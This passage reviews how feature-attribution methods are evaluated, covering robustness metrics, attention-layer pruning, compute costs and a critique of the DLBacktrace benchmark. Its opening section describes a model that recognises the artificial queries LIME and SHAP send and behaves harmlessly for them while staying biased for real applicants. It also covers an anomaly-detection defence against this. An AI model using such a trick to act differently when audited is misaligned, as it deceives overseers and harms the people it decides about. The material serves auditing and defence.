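Query-only methods can miss bias that a developer has deliberately hidden. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that a model can recognise the artificial inputs these methods create, because those inputs look unlike real data. A developer can then use a biased model for real applicants and a harmless one for everything else. LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless model, so their scores do not reveal the bias.

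Sarpong and Commey propose restricting queries to realistic inputs, but this requires a second model to generate them, which also has to be checked. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead uses anomaly detection to expose a model that behaves differently on the queries, and then recover a more accurate explanation. This worked on several real datasets. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered inputs are more realistic.

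*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against another attack, in which someone alters features to change the prediction and tries to keep them out of the explanation. It applies to classifiers that take a vote over many random groups of features. If the attacker changes at most T features, the guarantee is a number r such that

|changed features ∩ e highest-scoring features| ≥ r

for every attack that succeeds in changing the label. An attacker can change only the votes of groups that contain an altered feature. To flip the result, the altered features have to influence many votes, which raises their scores. The guarantee does not extend to an ordinary network.

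### Blaming the explanation for the model

A stability test can also penalise an attribution for correctly reflecting a change in the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing tests often do this because they count two inputs as similar if they look alike or lie close together. In one of its examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each value of an image made the model misclassify about half the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. A faithful attribution should change for the misclassified copies, because the model's prediction has changed.

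Their definition adds a condition on the output. An input x̃ is similar to x if

|F(x̃) − F(x)| ≤ δ  and  ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the class predicted for x. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attributions of similar inputs:

OSR(x) = E ‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖

Lower values are better. Kiourti and colleagues find similar inputs by training a generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network produces images, and another is trained to distinguish them from about 1,500 copies of the original. Extra terms in the training objective keep the predicted class the same and limit the change in the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a 32-by-32-pixel image and three minutes for a 224-by-224-pixel one.

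They then compared a well-trained and a badly trained model on each of three datasets. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, for example, the two models reached 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last on the good model but fourth on the bad one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last under the same measure. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both models for every dataset.

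The objection to the older tests is sound, but a consistent ranking is weak evidence for OSR. OSR compares raw scores, so a method whose scores are always small would rank well on any model. Kiourti and colleagues also set δ to 5, which allows a large change in a logit. They do not enforce the distance limit ρ directly.

A model can also give equal outputs for different reasons. In the example network, the inputs (1.1, 2.1) and (0.9, 2.1) both give an output of −3, so they count as similar even with δ = 0. But a slight increase in x1 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. The gradients, 3 and −1, are correct, yet OSR penalizes the difference between them. A fairer test would also require the model to respond to changes in the same way at both inputs, which is harder to check than a single logit.

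### Pruning attention layers

Attributions can also shift when the model changes slightly. Developers often remove attention layers from language models to save memory and time. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects attributions. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then used LIME and KernelSHAP to score the tokens in prompts from eight datasets, averaging over three random seeds. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only those tokens are kept.

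The most striking case is Llama-3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The table shows the results for LIME.

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.123 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

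Removing one layer cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters but barely changed accuracy. Removing three more layers restored most of the comprehensiveness. Such a large drop is not typical of removing a single layer. On the same questions, removing one layer changed comprehensiveness only from 0.344 to 0.347 for Mistral 7B and from 0.603 to 0.596 for Qwen-3 8B. Across the whole study, Tropeano and colleagues found that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and method.

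Part of the effect may come from how faithfulness is measured. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while both faithfulness measures are differences in confidence. If pruning makes a model less confident, its confidence has less room to drop, even if LIME ranks the tokens just as well. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge this. Testing a random ranking on each pruned model would help separate the effect of lower confidence from that of worse rankings.

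Agreement between LIME's top tokens and those that human annotators marked as relevant stayed fairly stable, though the annotators covered only a small sample. An explanation can therefore still look right after pruning has made it less faithful. Developers who compress a model need to repeat the faithfulness tests even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Counting passes

Repeated tests like these take a lot of computation. The pruning study used more than 6,000 GPU hours with only 200 examples per dataset. Estimating maximum sensitivity from 10 samples requires 11 attributions per input, so the more computation each attribution takes, the harder it is to test thoroughly.

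F is the compute needed for a forward pass, and B is the compute needed for a backward pass. *There is More to Attention* (2025) puts B at about 2F for a vision transformer. A backward pass can take much less, as Liu and colleagues found when they timed a language model, so 2F is a cautious estimate. The last column of the table assumes B = 2F and either an input with 500 features or a model with 500 units to score.

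| Method | Cost of one attribution | With 500 features or units |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP | F + B | 3F |
| DeepLIFT, attribution patching | 2F + B | 4F |
| Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, m samples | m·(F + B) | 150F for m = 50 |
| Leave-one-out scores | (d + 1)·F | 501F |
| Activation patching, u units | About u·F | 500F |
| LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE, n masks | n·F | 5,000F for n = 5,000 |
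| Shapley values from p random orders | About p·d·F | 5,000F for p = 10 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ·F | Infeasible |

F grows with the length of a text because attention compares every token with every other. Patching M components of a model on a text of S tokens takes time proportional to M·S² in the attention layers (*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026). If M also grows in proportion to S, as it does when a user scores every token, the total time grows with S³.

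The formulas leave out the overhead of the relevance rules. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found that LRP's overhead depends on the software but stays within ten times the original computation. In *There is More to Attention*, AttnLRP was among the slowest methods despite needing a fixed number of passes, because the fastest ones only combined attention weights from a single forward pass.

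One backward pass also gives the relevance of each unit but not the routes by which that relevance arrived. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) builds a graph of how relevance flows between the hidden states of a language model. A naive implementation needs a separate backward pass for every hidden state, so the software processes many hidden states in one batch and discards those with little relevance.

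Methods that need more passes often use less memory. A query runs the model as in ordinary use, so the software can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, whereas a backward pass needs all of them. *READ* (2026), which explains video models, reports that the backward methods it tested need additional memory proportional to N·L, for N blocks of layers and a sequence of length L. Its own streaming version needs memory proportional only to L but runs somewhat slower. Users can also save time by processing many queries or gradient steps at once, which uses more memory.

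### Measured speed and memory

Lee and Millan Arias timed DynamicLRP, which traces relevance through individual operations, against other methods on two image networks. They report expected gradients under the name GradSHAP.

| Network | Method | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient times input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
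| ViT-B/16 | Expected gradients | 3.32 | 8.6 GB |
| VGG16 | Size of the gradient | 156.83 | 0.89 GB |
| VGG16 | Standard LRP (Zennit) | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 8.90 | 0.90 GB |

On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP was about 60% faster than AttnLRP but used about 70% more memory. Lee and Millan Arias explain that DynamicLRP needs the complete computation graph, while AttnLRP's software keeps only the parts its rules use. The speeds are not directly comparable, because in this test DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final matrix product of each attention layer. On VGG16, DynamicLRP was slower than the specialised software and used more memory. Integrated gradients ran out of memory on the vision transformer with 12 GB available, so its speed is missing.

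All the LRP versions need one backward pass in principle, the same as gradient times input, but on the transformer they ran six to ten times slower than it did. That is still fast enough for most users, and the gap is small compared with the difference between 3 and 5,000 passes.

Sankarapu and colleagues published timings for two versions of DLBacktrace on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, using questions from the MMLU benchmark and a single RTX 4090 graphics card. Version 1 took 250 to 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours), depending on the length of the text. Version 2 took 12 to 18 seconds and, by their figures, is 20 to 1,400 times faster.

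They describe version 1's time as growing exponentially and also as rising about eightfold with every doubling of the length. These are different claims. Since 8 = 2³, an eightfold rise per doubling means that the time is proportional to the cube of the length:

time(2n) / time(n) = (2n)³ / n³ = 8

Under exponential growth, the factor would increase with every doubling. Software would show cubic growth if it did work proportional to S² for each of S tokens, though the published figures do not show the cause.

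The figures do not fit cubic growth very well either. If growth were cubic, a 120-fold rise in running time, from 250 to 30,000 seconds, would mean the text was about five times as long. Tokens processed per second would then fall by a factor of about 24, but the published range, 0.01 to 0.03, spans only a factor of three. Anyone who needs to predict the running time should measure it at several text lengths.

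Version 2 is also still slow for a method that makes one backward pass, taking 12 to 18 seconds per attribution. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so 3 billion weights and a thousand tokens require about 6 trillion operations, which this card can finish in well under a second. Most of the time is therefore probably software overhead. That is acceptable for a single explanation, but a sensitivity estimate that needs 11 attributions would take two to three minutes, and repeating it for 1,000 texts would take one and a half to two and a half days.

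## Reading a published comparison: the DLBacktrace benchmark

Anyone choosing an attribution method will mostly find evidence in papers that introduce one, where the developers compare their own method with older ones. The benchmark in the DLBacktrace paper, dated November 2024, is a useful case to work through. Sankarapu and colleagues ran three experiments:

- Loans: 1,024 records from the lender Lending Club and a small fully connected network with an accuracy of 0.89
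- Images: 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 75.85%
- Text: sentences from SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, and a BERT model with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and false negatives) of 0.926

The DLBacktrace paper concludes that its method "performs better in terms of robustness and accuracy across various model types". Its text experiment contradicts this, and its other two experiments are harder to interpret than they look in the tables.

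### Loan records and an unclear label

| Method | MPRT, mean | MPRT, range over four layers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLBacktrace | 0.562 | 0.552 to 0.579 | 2.201 |
| SHAP | 0.684 | 0.650 to 0.718 | 1.234 |
| LIME | 0.933 | 0.933 to 0.934 | 2.57 |

Lower is better in every column. Sankarapu and colleagues expand MPRT as "Maximal Perturbation Robustness Test" and define it as how far an input can change before its explanation changes significantly. By that definition, higher values should be better, because a robust explanation withstands a larger change. The definition also doesn't explain why the paper reports a separate value for each of the network's four layers.

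Both details fit the model parameter randomisation test, which has the same abbreviation. Its result is a similarity, so lower is better, and each layer can have its own value.

Seth and colleagues, from the same company, give a third expansion, "Mean Pixelwise Robustness", and cite the 2018 paper on randomization. Their formula averages the change in the model's output when one pixel changes. It doesn't include the attribution, so every method would get the same value on the same model, but the table has three different values. The software evidently differs from the printed formulas elsewhere too. The package's example gives a faithfulness of −0.57, but the printed formula averages products of absolute values and can't be negative.

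If the table does show the randomization test, DLBacktrace's lead is weak evidence. A value of 0.562 would mean that its scores still resemble those from a network with random weights. In a worked example, Sarpong and Commey count a cosine similarity below 0.1 as a pass, though the benchmark may use a different similarity measure. Critics of the test also found that a larger change doesn't show that a method is more faithful. LIME's result is odd too, because LIME has access only to the model's outputs, which randomization should change, yet its similarity stays at about 0.93 for every layer. The way the code compares the explanations may be the cause.

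Complexity measures how evenly the scores are spread over the features. If it is calculated in the usual way, as entropy with natural logarithms, DLBacktrace's 2.201 corresponds to equal scores on about nine features, SHAP's 1.234 to between three and four, and LIME's 2.57 to about thirteen. An explanation concentrated on fewer features is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate.

This comparison tested DLBacktrace against only LIME and SHAP. The evaluation package by Seth and colleagues also supports integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input for networks of this kind, so a broader comparison would have been possible.

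### Images and the missing infinities

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.010 | 1070* | 0.249 |
| Plain gradient | 0.011 | 154* | 0.253 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.018 | 158* | 0.252 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.009 | 169* | 0.253 |
| DLBacktrace | 0.199 | 0.617 | 0.199 |

An asterisk means that some batches returned infinite values, which Sankarapu and colleagues left out of the average. They do not report how many.

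Maximum sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues defined it, is a difference between two lists of scores, so it can't be infinite if the scores are finite. The software probably divided by something that was sometimes zero, such as the size of the original scores. Grad-CAM, for example, ends with a ReLU, so it can return a map of all zeros. Divisors near zero would also inflate the finite values. Medians would have been more informative, because one inflated value can dominate a mean. If 499 images had a sensitivity of 0.5 and one had 76,750, the mean would be 154. Yeh and colleagues measured 0.93 for integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, so values in the hundreds suggest a fault in the calculation more than in the methods.

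The faithfulness correlation is the strongest result for DLBacktrace. If the test removed 100 random sets of pixels per image, the average over 500 images would have a standard error from chance of only about 0.0045, so the lead would be too large to be sampling noise. But a correlation of 0.199 is still low, because it means the scores account for only roughly 4% (0.199²) of the variation in the output.

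The choice of comparison methods also helps DLBacktrace. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, which don't predict the effect of removing a pixel unless they are multiplied by the size of the change. The table omits gradient times input, so readers can't tell how much of DLBacktrace's lead comes from its rules and how much from taking the pixel's value into account. Integrated gradients also uses the pixel's value, but its result depends on a reference input that is missing from the description of the experiment.

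The small images may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. A standard ResNet-34 shrinks its input by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels is reduced to a single cell at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM on that layer would give every pixel the same score, unless the developers enlarged the images or modified the network.

In pixel flipping, which removes the most relevant pixels first, the four other methods score within 0.004 of one another. The table includes no random ranking for comparison, so it is unclear whether any of them beat chance. DLBacktrace's pixel-flipping score of 0.199 is identical to its faithfulness correlation. That may be a coincidence, but anyone repeating the experiment should check for a copying error.

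The model is weak, since ResNets commonly exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Sankarapu and colleagues observe that low-performing models tend to have unstable explanations, so the sensitivity results might differ on a better network.

### Text, where DLBacktrace came fourth

For text, the DLBacktrace benchmark replaced tokens with a neutral one, such as the unknown-word marker, and measured the area under both removal curves.

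| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −6.7 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.6 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| Attention rollout | 16.1 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| DLBacktrace | 15.4 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.0 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| Random scores | 25.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | 27.8 | 19.3 | −8.4 |

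Gradient times input did worse than random scores on all three measures. DLBacktrace clearly beat random scores, but its area difference was less than a third of that of integrated gradients. This may be partly because DLBacktrace's default mode has no negative scores and ranks words by absolute size. Suppose three words contribute 4, 1 and −3 to an output of 2. Removing them in signed order gives an area difference of 4.67. Ranking by absolute size puts the −3 second, and the difference falls to 2. The lack of signs can't be the whole explanation, though, because attention rollout has no negative scores either and still did better than DLBacktrace.

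### The missing rival and the missing error margins

None of the three experiments includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method most similar to DLBacktrace. Sankarapu and colleagues took their text measure from the AttnLRP paper, so they knew of a version for transformers. When Malik and colleagues, from the same company, later included LRP in their pruning study, models pruned with LRP lost less accuracy at moderate pruning rates than those pruned with DLBacktrace.

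The tables have no error margins, and each experiment uses a single trained network. All the authors work for the company that owns DLBacktrace, which gives them a stake in the result. Reporting a fourth-place result counts in their favour, but independent testing is still needed, and there appears to be none. The results also come from an older version of the software. Sankarapu and colleagues have since rewritten the engine and list critical fixes for BERT, RoBERTa and Llama, so the text experiment in particular needs repeating.

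### Opposite results for integrated gradients on BERT

Integrated gradients won the text experiment by a wide margin, but in the BERT experiments by You and colleagues, it came last of five methods on SST, with a difference of only 0.12. It did even worse on the longer IMDB reviews, where they removed tokens in blocks of 16.

Several differences in procedure could explain the reversal:

- Removal: You and colleagues hide a token through the attention mask, so other tokens can't draw on it. A replacement token stays in the sentence and can still affect the output. If integrated gradients used the same token as its reference, the test would favour it.
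- Scale: Sankarapu and colleagues describe the measured output as the model's confidence, but a probability can't produce a negative area. They probably used logits and a horizontal axis that doesn't run from 0 to 1. If the axis counts tokens, long sentences weigh more.
- Settings: neither description gives the reference input or the number of steps for integrated gradients, or how the method turned the scores of an embedding into one score per token.
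- Normalisation: You and colleagues divide each example's scores by their sum. This turns scores of 1 and −3 into −0.5 and 1.5, which reverses their order. If the removal curves used these scores, integrated gradients would suffer whenever its total was negative, while attention rollout would be unaffected.
- Model: You and colleagues name the public BERT checkpoint they used. The example code from Sankarapu and colleagues loads the same one, but the benchmark may have used another.

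When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explain the same output and the same features, then comparing the references and the treatment of absent features, and then measuring the approximation error. The same checks suit two studies of one method. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks. The published details of the two studies here are too sparse to complete them.

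A direct test would run integrated gradients on the shared checkpoint with both kinds of removal, several references and a random ranking, which wouldn't take much compute. Until someone does this, neither study is a good reason to adopt or reject integrated gradients for BERT.

### A reporting procedure

Most of these questions would not arise if the paper had followed a reporting checklist. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions, though they do not present it as an agreed standard. A researcher comparing methods should complete it for each one, and include a random ranking and the closest existing method as baselines.

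1. Name the model, its training data and the exact number explained. The benchmark's networks and their accuracy are clear, but not whether the attributions explain logits or probabilities.
2. Define a feature, and list any changes to the scores, such as taking absolute values, normalising or smoothing. The features here are loan fields, pixels and tokens. The treatment of signs is unclear.
3. Give the reference input or distribution. For SHAP this means the background records, and for DLBacktrace the scaling of the loan fields, since its rules use zero as a fixed reference. The experiment descriptions include neither.
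4. Explain what replaces an absent feature. The text experiment gives the unknown-word marker as an example, while the image experiment leaves the replacement open.
5. State the path or sampling design, including the number of steps or samples. For DLBacktrace, add the mode and the starting relevance. The tables list only "DLBacktrace", although the default and contrastive modes can give different rankings.
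6. List the formal properties that each method satisfies and those it lacks. DLBacktrace's default mode is not implementation-invariant. In the earlier network where x2 cancels out, it gives x2 a score of 0.67, but it would give x2 nothing in the equivalent network y = ReLU(x1).
7. Report approximation error, random seeds and the variation between runs. In a worked example for integrated gradients, Sarpong and Commey use 200 steps and report an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps. The benchmark gives one value per method and measure.
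8. Run a randomization test, and name the similarity measure and the order of the layers. The loan experiment probably includes such a test under an unclear name. The image and text experiments have none.
9. Include at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Only the image experiment has both. The loan experiment doesn't measure faithfulness, and the text experiment doesn't measure stability.
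10. State the known failure modes that apply. For DLBacktrace, these include positive scores for inputs that lower the output and relevance lost to biases. Sankarapu and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of integrated gradients and Shapley values, but list only advantages for their own method.
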